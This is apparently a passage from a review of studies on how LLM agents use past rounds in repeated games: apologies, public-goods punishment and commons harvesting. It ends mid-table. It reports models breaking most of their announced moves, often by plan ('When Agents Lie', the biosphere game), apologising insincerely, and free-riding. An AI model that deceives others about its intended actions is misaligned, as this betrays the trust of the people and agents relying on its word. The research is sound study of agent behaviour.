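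Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested GPT-5.4 in a repeated game of hide-and-seek, where one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. Its opponents were programs that kept a numerical estimate of what it would do next. When the researchers put that estimate in the prompt, GPT-5.4 picked the best move in 96.3% of decisions, up from 66.7%. When it had to infer the estimate from the record, its answers were less accurate than always guessing 50%. This newer and stronger model therefore also had trouble with the inference, although it used the estimate well when given it. The comparison covers only 54 decisions, and players in hide-and-seek cannot gain by cooperating.

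In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found a different weakness in three open-weight models, which had useful information about their opponent but used it poorly. They trained a simple statistical predictor to estimate the opponent's strategy from a model's internal activity. Its estimates were more accurate than those the models gave when asked, so a method that relies on answers, like the multiple-choice questions in the Columbia study, may understate what a model has picked up from the record. In about 95% of the games, the best reply to the predictor's estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play.

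Adding the internal estimates to the prompt changed the models' moves considerably but did not reliably raise their payoffs. GPT-5.4 did benefit from such help, but the two results need not conflict, because GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model and received the opponent's true estimate. Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models' updates to their estimates matched Bayes' rule less closely as a game went on, and by round ten the match was less than half as close as at the start.

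### Who apologized

An agent that can send messages could explain a defection instead of leaving the opponent to guess. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied what Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 say after a breach. As in the experiment by Pal and colleagues, the researchers wrote an invented outcome into the prompt. Two copies of the same model then each decided whether to apologize, in at most 30 words, and gave a reason. After seeing the other's decision and message, each copy chose its next move. Each scenario was separate and ended with that move, so the models did not play out a game over several rounds.

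The game used penalties instead of points. In the standard version, each player got 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got 10 and the defector got 0. Two other versions changed the penalties for mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Each model faced each outcome 30 times.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologized after defecting, whether alone (DC) or together with the other copy (DD), and rarely apologized otherwise. Claude apologized in 17 of 30 cases after exploiting the other copy and in 6 of 30 after being exploited. Mistral always apologized, whether it had exploited the other copy or been exploited.

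The agents apologized for moves they had never made. The record gave no motive for those moves, but some agents supplied one. In one message, Mistral wrote that it had defected to reduce its penalties.

### What followed an apology

The next table shows how often each copy cooperated on its next move in scenarios where one had exploited the other and then apologized. The last column is P(C|CD), the measure of forgiveness used throughout, for the player that received the apology.

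| Model | Apologizing copy cooperated | Exploited copy cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

An apology is useful evidence only if agents that apologize later behave differently from agents that don't. Claude's apologies were useful evidence after it had exploited the other copy, since it then cooperated 73% of the time when it apologized and 41% when it didn't. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated 49% of the time when it apologized and 94% when it didn't, so its apologies misled the other copy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologized so consistently after defecting that no comparison is possible.

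Gemini's exploited copies defected more than half the time, although the copies that had apologized to them almost always cooperated. The exploited copies may have distrusted the apology, wanted to retaliate first, or believed the apology and taken advantage of it, since defecting against a cooperator brings no penalty. The results don't show which explanation is right, or how much the apologies changed the models' behavior. The models chose when to apologize, and the experiment had no control group that went straight from the same outcome to the next move. Assigning apologies at random would make it possible to measure their effect.

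### One more round of history

In a second set of scenarios, the prompt also listed the outcome of the previous round and which of the two copies had apologized in it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini still apologized almost every time they had defected. Claude's apologies depended heavily on the earlier ones, and it seems to have returned apologies much as tit-for-tat returns cooperation. After exploiting the other copy, Claude apologized about 70% of the time if both had apologized in the previous round, but only 23% if only Claude had. After mutual defection, the figures were 98% and 42%.

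For Mistral, the extra round affected the moves more. When it saw only that it had just been exploited, both copies apologized and then defected in all 30 cases. With one more round in the record, both cooperated in 103 of 480 cases, and in nearly all of those the players had also cooperated in the earlier round. Llama-3.3-70B responded similarly when Pal and colleagues showed it two rounds. Both models cooperated more often after a defection that followed cooperation than after a defection with no history, as they should under the rule for accidents when *p* is high.

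### Paying compensation

An agent that plans to defect again can apologize as easily as one that doesn't, because a purely verbal apology doesn't lower its payoff. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) uses a mathematical model to show that apologies can sustain an agreement even when mistakes are frequent, provided that apologizing lowers the apologizer's payoff and the apologies are sincere enough.

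Ufeoshi and colleagues let an apologizing agent compensate the other by taking over some of its penalty. If one copy had a penalty of 0 and the other 10, a transfer of 5 left them with 5 each. No model took over any penalty after it had cooperated. The table shows what happened after one copy had exploited the other. All four models apologized every time in these cases.

| Model | Apologies with payment | Average payment | Both cooperated next, with payment | Both cooperated next, without payment |
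|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | Only one case |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | No cases |

Gemini provides the best evidence that payment can help. Its apologizing copies cooperated every time, whether or not they paid, so a payment did not help predict their next move. Yet the exploited copies cooperated in all 8 cases with a payment and in only 4 of the 22 without one. This gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the apologizing copies chose when to pay, and whatever led them to pay may also have affected the exploited copies.

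Mistral showed the opposite pattern. It paid every time, and the exploited copy cooperated in one of 30 cases. Mistral also paid after every mutual defection, giving 2 points on average. Both copies could pay in that situation, so equal payments would have left neither worse off. The payments were also partly hypothetical, because the scenario ended with the next move and nobody added up the final penalties.

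### When words and moves disagree

Some of the broken promises look more like confusion than deceit. Option A meant defection and option B cooperation, but Claude proposed in one message to "try cooperating with mutual OptionA", which raises both players' penalties in every version of the game. In 13 cases, Claude apologized without paying even though it had cooperated, and both copies then defected. In the scenarios with compensation, each time Mistral had been exploited, it recommended that both players choose option A and then did so itself. An agent that has mixed up the labels can defect while trying to keep its word. A short quiz on the rules, like the one Fontana and colleagues used, would have shown how often this happened.

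*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents said with what they did in games that the models actually played. Groups of five agents played for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move. One game was the diner's dilemma, in which the players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish and let the others help pay for it.

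GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in this game and Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4%, usually as planned in advance. GPT-5.2 announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, while Llama did the reverse, which brought its groups to almost full cooperation. Counting broken announcements alone would make the two models look equally untrustworthy.

Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the diner's dilemma. In the second round, when it had a record of what everyone had announced and ordered, it broke 6% of its announcements, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. Over the same rounds, its ratings of how much it trusted the other agents rose from 1.0 to 2.9 on a five-point scale.

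## Public-goods games: contributing, free-riding and punishing

In a public-goods game, the record covers several players, but an agent that withholds its contribution hurts all of them. Costly punishment lets the agent respond to one player by giving up some of its own points to take a larger number from that player.

Suppose four players get 20 tokens each per round, and every token in the common pool returns 0.4 tokens to each of them. If three players contribute everything and the fourth keeps everything, the free-rider earns 44 tokens and the others earn 24 each. A contributor can then withhold its own 20 tokens in the next round, or it can punish the free-rider by spending 1 token to remove 3, the usual ratio in these experiments.

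| Response | The responding player | The free-rider | Each other contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold 20 tokens next round | +12 | −8 | −8 |
| Spend 4 tokens on punishment | −4 | −12 | 0 |

Four tokens of punishment cancel exactly what the free-rider gained by not contributing. If the free-rider then contributes everything in the next round, each of the other players gets 8 tokens more, so the punisher recovers its cost at once. But every contributor gets this benefit, and each would prefer that someone else paid for the punishment.

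People usually start by contributing about half of their tokens and then contribute less and less. In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Contributions stay high when players can punish each other. In the final round, they were about 3 tokens without punishment and about 15 with it.

Much of the decline comes from conditional cooperation, which means contributing more when others contribute more. People who do this typically add 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token from the others. If everyone gives 70% of what the others gave in the previous round, an average contribution of 10 tokens falls to 7 in the next round and 4.9 in the one after.

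### Contributions that do not decline

Teo had groups of four Qwen 2.5 agents, shown the full record of past rounds, play for ten rounds, using models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo analyses their play with level-k theory, in which a level-0 player chooses without considering the others and a player at any higher level gives the best reply to players one level below. In a game won by whoever guesses closest to two-thirds of the average, level 0 might guess 50, level 1 would guess 33 and level 2 would guess 22. Teo concludes that a model's size largely determines its level and that the model stays at this level throughout a game.

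In a single-round public-goods game, contributing nothing is the best reply to anything the others do. The theory therefore predicts that every player above level 0 will contribute nothing, so contributions can't distinguish the higher levels of reasoning. Teo instead treats stronger conditional cooperation as a sign of deeper reasoning, although conditional cooperation measures reciprocity.

To measure how strongly the models respond to other players' contributions, Teo told them what the others would contribute and asked what they would contribute themselves. Each extra token from the others raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's contribution by 0.12 to 0.23 tokens and the largest model's by 0.47 to 0.70, depending on the temperature. The largest model reacted about as strongly as people do. Yet in the repeated game, average contributions rose slightly at every model size, by 0.13 to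 0.24 tokens a round.

Teo takes the lack of a decline in contributions as evidence that the models do not revise their beliefs during a game. But contributions can also stay flat when agents use the record in every round. If each of four copies of a model contributes 4 tokens plus 60% of the others' average, they settle at 10 tokens each, because 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10. If a permanent free-rider replaces one copy, the other three drop to about 6.7 tokens each. Human groups often contain such free-riders, but a group of copies may not.

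*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found the same lack of decline in a larger comparison, in which small and mid-sized open-weight models played a similar four-player, ten-round game. Of the eleven models with enough data, eight started close to the human level of half the endowment, but none ended near the human level of 15%. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same, and only Qwen3-32B contributed less, dropping from 15% to nothing. Contributions by a simple program that imitates human conditional cooperators fell from 48% to 7% in the same game.

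*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports that contributions fell in a three-player game run with Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Agents saw the whole group's record and knew that the game would last ten rounds. In each round they either contributed 10 points or kept them. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and split it equally, so a contributor got back 3.7, 6.7 or 9.7 of its own 10 points. The models contributed more often when the multiplier was higher. Contribution rates generally started at 40% to 60% and were lower toward the end, with a steeper early drop when the prompt was in Vietnamese instead of English.

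This decline could be a response to free-riders in the record or to the approaching end of the game, since every game had a known length. The prompts also assigned personalities. Agents with a selfish personality contributed at most about 2% of the time, while some agents with a cooperative one kept contributing and others stopped. The groups therefore had some variety, which groups of identical agents can lack, and this may be why they behaved more like human groups.

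### Responding to neighbours

Agents can match the average human contribution even if they use the record of past rounds differently from people. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma on a network, reusing the design of an experiment with people. Each agent chose one move for all its neighbours, so it could not defect against just one of them. Its prompt showed the neighbours' moves and payoffs from the previous round only.

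The researchers tried nine open-weight models on a grid of 625 agents, each with four neighbours. They continued with a Llama 4 model because its average cooperation was closest to people's. Cooperation fell early and then stabilized, as it had in the human experiment. It averaged 29%, compared with 37% for people.

The agents matched people less well in how they responded to their neighbours. Among people, the chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had cooperated, and the line depended on whether the person had just cooperated or defected. The agents' responses were not linear and were often steeper. On the grid, their response after defecting sloped in the opposite direction from people's. Their chance of cooperating differed from the human figure by an average of 39 percentage points after they had cooperated and 22 after they had defected.

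Individual cooperation rates on the grid also varied less among agents than among people, with standard deviations of 7 and 17 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought the response after cooperation closer to the human one but did not remove the mismatch.

### A choice between two groups

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model each chose, in every one of 15 rounds, between a group with sanctions and a group without. They then contributed up to 20 tokens to their group's pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared among the members. Agents in the group with sanctions could spend up to 20 further tokens, each of which either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away. Agents kept any of these further tokens they didn't spend. If nobody spent any, each agent earned 52 tokens a round when everyone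 contributed fully and 40 when nobody contributed.

Each agent saw its own choices, reasons and results from the last five rounds, including any punishment it had received. It also saw what every other player had done, but the software renumbered the players each round. An agent could still punish a low contribution in the current round, but it could not recognize a repeat low contributor or later take revenge on a particular punisher.

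The researchers compared conventional models with reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. In the table, free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The last column is calculated from the published averages. A reward only moves a token between players, while a punishment destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. The difference between what a group would have earned without punishment, given its contributions, and what it earned therefore measures how much its members punished.

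| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Punishment tokens per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 | 0.5 |
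| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 | 2.6 |

The first four are conventional models, and each contributed more than any reasoning model. In the human experiment that inspired the design, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and assigned 1.66 punishments for every reward. All the models preferred rewards to punishments, so Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understand deterrence. The ratio also depends on how many rewards a model gives, so a low ratio does not mean little punishment. Llama punished about as much as o3-mini at medium effort but gave far more rewards.

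Punishment was probably not what kept Llama's contributions high. Llama usually contributed 94% of its tokens. In single test runs, it contributed 94% when a punishment removed only 1 token and 92% when punishing cost three times as much. Llama often mentioned the group's total earnings when explaining its choices, but o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff in a group without sanctions. When the researchers raised the pool's multiplier to 2.5, o1-mini lost fewer tokens by contributing, yet its contribution fell to 1.4 tokens.

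### Does reasoning cause free-riding?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, average contributions within the o3-mini family rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens. If reasoning in itself caused free-riding, as the title suggests, they should have fallen. All the reasoning models in the study also came from OpenAI, and o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort had only one run each.

Results from newer models give little support to a general rule about cooperation. Affonso tested 25 models in cooperation games and found rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of this variation than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Reasoning made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated 28.5% of the time in its ordinary version and 26.5% in its thinking version.

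Reasoning models can also be strongly reciprocal. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with generous counterparts and 18% of the time with extortionate ones. A group of such models might therefore contribute steadily or hardly at all, depending on its first rounds.

### Punishment in fixed groups

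In the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents could choose to avoid sanctions, which makes the effect of punishment hard to measure. Teo compared fixed groups with and without a punishment stage. The next table gives average contributions in the final round. The targeting column shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed, so a positive number means that higher contributors received more punishment. The last column gives the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it assigned in the next.

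| Model size | Without punishment | With punishment | Change | Targeting | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

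Punishment did not raise contributions at any model size. Models of three sizes clearly punished higher contributors more, but the largest model mostly punished low contributors, as an agent trying to deter free-riding would. Some people also punish high contributors, often to retaliate for earlier punishment. Teo rules out retaliation for the models because the correlations are close to zero and because two of the three sizes already targeted high contributors in the first round. The 7-billion-parameter model, however, punished low contributors at first and only later switched to punishing high contributors.

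The human gain of about 12 tokens is a demanding standard for the 7-billion-parameter model. Human contributions had fallen to 3 tokens without punishment, which left plenty of room for improvement. The model already contributed 15.6 of 20 tokens, so it could gain at most 4.4. That limit could explain a small gain, but not a fall in contributions.

Bin Tareaf found larger falls in contributions with the same price of punishment. Final-round contributions dropped significantly in four of nine models, by up to 53% of the endowment. The models that spent most on punishment also had the largest drops, but it is unclear which caused the other, since falling contributions also give agents more to punish. Two models never punished, and their contributions did not change. In games without punishment, one always contributed everything and the other always half, so their groups had no free-riders to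 deter.

### Adding a one-word message

Agents might need less punishment if they could agree on what to contribute. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, kept the punishment stage and let each player send one word to the group beforehand. The four players in each group were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The prompt instructed each player to maximize its own score over ten rounds and included every past contribution and punishment.

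| Pool multiplied by | Messages | Contribution rate | Average total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

Even without messages, the agents with the lower multiplier earned less than the 200 tokens each they would have earned by never contributing or punishing, because punishment destroyed more than contributions created. Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that messages made this worse at the lower multiplier because agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. They report the best possible outcome for the group at the higher multiplier.

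The payoffs do not fit that account. With a multiplier of 4.0, ten rounds of full contribution should earn each player 800 tokens, not 480. Either each player lost 320 tokens through punishment even though everyone contributed fully, or the games with messages were shorter. Six rounds of full contribution would earn 480. If the games with messages also lasted six rounds at the lower multiplier, the average payoff per round rose from 18.4 to 21.3 tokens, so messages helped there too. The rise in contribution rates is the safer finding because it does not depend on the number of rounds in the same way. Since every group could punish, the experiment cannot show whether messages would work without punishment.

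### Why punishment did not help

Unattractive payoffs are the weakest explanation for why punishment did not raise contributions. The price of 1 token to remove 3 is the same as in human experiments where punishment works, and in Bin Tareaf's experiment the typical model spent 2.5 tokens per agent per round on punishment.

Some models may not come up with punishment as a way to deter free-riding. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let groups of six GPT-OSS-120B agents propose rules and vote on them during several kinds of game. In the public-goods game, an agent could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player. No agent proposed that players punish one another in any of the 30 deliberations, ten of which were in this game. But an automated search for good rules produced a rule to contribute all 10 tokens and spend 1 token punishing anyone who contributes less. Groups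 given the rules from this search scored higher on a measure that combined productivity, survival and free-riding.

The instruction to contribute everything could have produced the higher score alone, so the score is not evidence that punishment worked. The deliberating agents also had a reason to avoid spending tokens, since the software removed the poorest player every ten rounds. One of their rules did include a deterrent, a 5% penalty for contributing too little, but individual players did not have to pay to enforce it.

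Other agents clearly stated the purpose of punishment. In the experiment by Madmoun and Lahlou, DeepSeek-V3 justified punishing the lowest contributor as a way to sustain cooperation, although it had first read another model's lesson about earlier games. Among the more cooperative models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested, 85% of the reasons for rewarding or punishing mentioned encouraging cooperation. About 31% mentioned avoiding retaliation, even though renumbering the players ruled out targeted revenge in later rounds. A failure to understand punishment is more plausible for the small models that punished high contributors than for language models in general.

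Teo's results may reflect what the record left out more than how the models used it. The printed punishment prompt shows only the current round's contributions, not whether anyone punished the agent in the previous round. Without that information the agent could not base its punishments on retaliation, so correlations near zero would be expected. Unreadable answers counted as zero punishment, which would push the correlations further toward zero.

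The printed prompts for the contribution stage do not mention punishment either, but list past contributions and earnings. The threat of punishment therefore could not deter an agent. An agent could detect past punishment only if the earnings figure included it, and only by calculating what its contribution should have earned and noticing the shortfall. Human players, by contrast, know the rules and see that others have punished them.

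A direct test would use invented rounds, as Pal and colleagues did for the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent would read that it had contributed 5 tokens while the others contributed 15, and would then choose its next contribution. Half of the prompts would add that two players had each spent 3 tokens on punishing the agent. A second pair of prompts would change the agent's past contribution to 20 and again include the punishment in only one. An agent that treats punishment as a response to low contributions should contribute more when punished for giving 5, but not when punished for giving 20. An agent that responds only to the loss of tokens might contribute less in both cases, and punishment would then lower contributions, as it did in Bin Tareaf's groups.

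## Commons games: when the past also changes the resource

In a commons game, past harvests also change the remaining stock. An agent can therefore respond to that stock, to what the other players did, or to both.

Suppose GovSim's lake is full, with 100 tons of fish. Four of the five agents catch 10 tons each and the fifth catches 40. The remaining 20 tons double to 40. The table shows what happens if all five agents then catch the same amount.

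| Catch per agent | Total catch | Fish left | Stock next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 6 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 8 | 40 | 0 | Collapse |

Agents that look only at the stock would each catch 4 tons a month to keep it steady, or 2 tons a month for two months to refill the lake. If they refill it, each agent catches 4 fewer tons in total over those two months, then 6 more tons in every later month. An agent that reciprocates might instead raise its catch to punish the fifth agent, but this shrinks the stock for everyone, including itself.

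The stock also contains some information about past play. If the agents take more than 50 tons from a full lake, the next month's stock shows the total catch but not who took it. If they take 50 tons or less, the lake refills to 100 tons and the stock doesn't show who held back.

### What a GovSim agent remembers

Piatti and colleagues ran GovSim for up to 12 simulated months with five copies of the same model. If the agents ask for more fish than the lake holds, the software divides the available fish at random. After the fishing, a software-controlled "mayor" reads out each agent's catch by name. The agents then hold a discussion, after which each one writes down anything from the conversation that it needs for planning and draws general conclusions from its memories.

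At the next harvest, the model receives the rules and a dated list of memories. In the published examples, these include the stock, the agent's own catch, notes from discussions (such as an agreed limit of 10 tons) and the agent's conclusions. The other agents' catches appear in the discussion but not in these lists. If the lists always omit them, an agent has a record of who overfished only if it wrote that down. GovSim agents therefore write part of their own record. The researchers did not compare this record with a full transcript.

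### Survival by model

GovSim has two other scenarios with the same equations, one where shepherds share a pasture and one where factory owners pollute a river. The table shows how often groups kept the resource going for all 12 months, with five runs per scenario.

| Model | All scenarios | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 100% | 20% | 40% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 60% | 80% | 0% |
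| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The eleven other models never made the resource last the full year. Seven of them, including Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, used it all up in the first month of every run. This cannot have been retaliation, because there were no earlier actions to retaliate against.

GPT-4 Turbo preserved every fishery but lost every pasture after two months, a difference that retaliation also doesn't easily explain. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier to reason about because it involves only fish, while the pasture involves both sheep and grass.

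A fishery can survive without being managed well. GPT-4o's fisheries all survived, but each agent caught an average of only 71 of a possible 120 tons over the year.

### Telling agents the safe limit

Piatti and colleagues also tested universalization, the idea of judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They added the answer to the agents' memories: if everyone catches more than a certain number of tons, the stock will shrink next month. The software, not the agents, calculated the number. Groups given this sentence survived four months longer on average.

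For some models, the sentence replaced a calculation they could not do. In a separate test, Claude 3 Haiku worked out the safe limit correctly in only 9% of fishery problems, even when it could assume that everyone would catch the same amount. With the sentence, its fisheries survived all year in every run instead of collapsing in the first month.

Llama-3-70B solved all of those fishery problems, but when the researchers simply asked how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount only 4% of the time. With the sentence, all of its fisheries survived too, though its pastures still collapsed in the first month. The model may also have treated the number in the sentence as a suggested catch. Testing an explanation of regrowth without a number would help to separate these effects.

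Across models, the share of sustainable choices in the separate test explained 92% of the variation in survival time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test used almost the same prompt as the first month of the game.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) repeats the explanation that most GovSim failures come from poor reasoning about long-term consequences. But agents can also reject a solution they have found. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version of GovSim in which five agents write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The agents drafted laws that would have saved the group, then voted them down. Some of these laws removed members, so an agent might have opposed them even if it understood perfectly how the resource regrows. Longer reasoning helped somewhat, as did starting with resources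 in the treasury.

### Discussion and a greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues report that, without discussion, the share of harvests above the sustainable limit rose by 22 percentage points, from about 24% to about 45%, averaged over the four models tested.

Survival time fell by only about a month, which could be due to chance. GPT-4o's fisheries still survived in every run without discussion, although 32% of catches were above the limit. Lower catches by other agents or in later months probably offset these, as one would expect if agents take the stock into account.

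The researchers also used GPT-4 Turbo to classify the agents' statements during discussions. Over half were negotiation, and only 1% were excuses or punishments.

In another test, a newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. It had not seen the earlier rounds, and its instructions said that it wanted to make money and did not care whether any fish would be left. The overall survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. Every fishery survived, but every pasture collapsed, after an average of 4.4 months, and so did every river, after an average of 3.4 months. The collapses came soon after the newcomer arrived, so the original agents had little time to respond.

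One fishery conversation from a GPT-4 run resembles the example at the start of this section. The newcomer had caught 40 tons out of a total of 80. Another agent asked it to reconsider, and it agreed to discuss a more balanced plan. The other agent responded to the newcomer's behavior but did not retaliate. The reported averages don't show whether the original agents also raised their catches in the groups that collapsed.

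### An energy reserve with no record of past rounds

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3. Four copies of the same model shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each agent needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and had 7.25 kWh of its own to store during the day. If all four agents stored all of it and saved nothing, the group would need 11 kWh a night from the reserve.

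In each round, the agents chose using a prompt that described only their own current battery and demand, the state of the reserve and the expected inflow. They could not communicate or see any past actions, even their own, so they could not retaliate.

The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full. The researchers varied this peak inflow from 13.75 to 9.17 kWh per round. When the peak was at least 11 kWh, all three models kept the reserve very close to half full or fuller. When it was 9.17 kWh, they drained the reserve almost completely in 29 of 30 runs.

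Each agent could switch off up to 3 kWh of its demand per night, and switching off about half a kWh each would have prevented this by closing the gap between 11 and 9.17 kWh.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the models to impatient optimizers that give too little weight to later rounds. But Grok's results also fit a simpler rule of storing everything, switching nothing off and taking the rest from the reserve. At the lowest inflow, agents following this rule would request 1.11 times the peak inflow on average over the first 12 rounds, and the paper's equations imply that the reserve would run out in about round 14. Grok's requests averaged 1.11 times the peak, and its reserves first ran out after 14.3 rounds on average. The same rule keeps the reserve healthy when inflow is plentiful, so Grok's success in those conditions is not evidence that it was trying to conserve the reserve.

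Higher reasoning effort helped only Gemini, not GPT or Grok. With the lowest inflow, Gemini's reserve averaged 46% below the level of fastest regrowth at low effort and 10% below it at high effort. According to the paper, limited planning, a poor understanding of regrowth and a failure to coordinate could all explain the depletion, and the experiment cannot distinguish among them.

### Strategies written in advance for up to 256 players

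In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write complete strategies before the game, first in words and then as programs. Half of the prompts asked for a selfish attitude and half for a collective one, using several synonyms for each. The programs played 20 rounds in groups of 4 to 256. They could use the stock and the number of players that had cooperated in each past round, but could not identify individual players.

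In the commons game, a cooperator takes half of its equal share of the stock and a defector takes its whole share. A full stock grows back completely if everyone cooperates, but nothing is left to grow if everyone defects. If one of four players defects, a full stock recovers to only 84%, and one round of cooperation by all four then raises it to 91%. The effects of a single defection therefore last beyond the next round even if nobody retaliates.

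After inspecting the programs, Willis and colleagues concluded that the strategies relied mainly on the stock and less on the other players' actions. Claude's selfish strategies, for example, took a lot at first and cooperated more later, probably because the stock had fallen. Someone who saw only the record of moves could interpret this as forgiveness.

Whether the strategies conserved the resource depended on the model, the requested attitude and the size of the group. Collective strategies from Claude and GPT did well at every group size when they played among themselves. Gemini's did well in groups of four, but groups of 64 scored only about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (the lowest total harvest) to 1 (the highest).

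The researchers also simulated users who copied the model and attitude of more successful users. In the long run, groups of four reached 91% on this scale and groups of 64 only 15%. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective strategies, which is unlikely in a group of 64. Other users then copy these strategies because they produce large harvests.

### A game with false information

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had 20 copies of GPT-5-mini play a game in which they built industry and armies, attacked their neighbours in a network and used up a shared biosphere. The researchers falsely told the agents that green energy could restore the biosphere, when it could only slow its loss.

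The agents chose an action each turn. Depending on the condition, they saw their neighbours' resources, announcements of planned attacks and a summary of how truthful each neighbour had been. In most runs, they did not see how much of the biosphere remained.

About 44% of announcements did not match the agent's next action, and the share rose to 65% when the prompt allowed lying. Most mismatches were threats without an attack or attacks on a different target. Agents promised peace and then attacked in at most about 2% of announcements. Some mismatches may have been changes of plan, since agents received new information before acting.

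Information about neighbours' truthfulness increased the share of the biosphere left at the end from 40% to 54% when agents had no permission to lie, and from 46% to 61% when they had it. This increase could have come from fighting rather than restraint, because armies can use up the biosphere and battles destroy armies. When agents could see their neighbours' resources, attacks almost tripled, and the share of the biosphere left rose from 3.5% to 22.6%.

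Showing agents how much of the biosphere remained did not make them conserve more. When the biosphere started large, 57% of it was left at the end if agents had this information, compared with 73% if they did not, although the paper's abstract says that the information reduced depletion. The researchers suggest that agents were less careful once they knew that plenty remained. When the biosphere started small, every run ended in extinction with or without the information. Each condition had only five runs.

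### Separating misjudgment from retaliation

The four experiments differ in whether an agent could have responded to other players at all.

| Experiment | When agents choose | Stock shown | Other players' past behavior shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | Every month | Yes | Each agent's catch, by name |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Every round | Yes | None |
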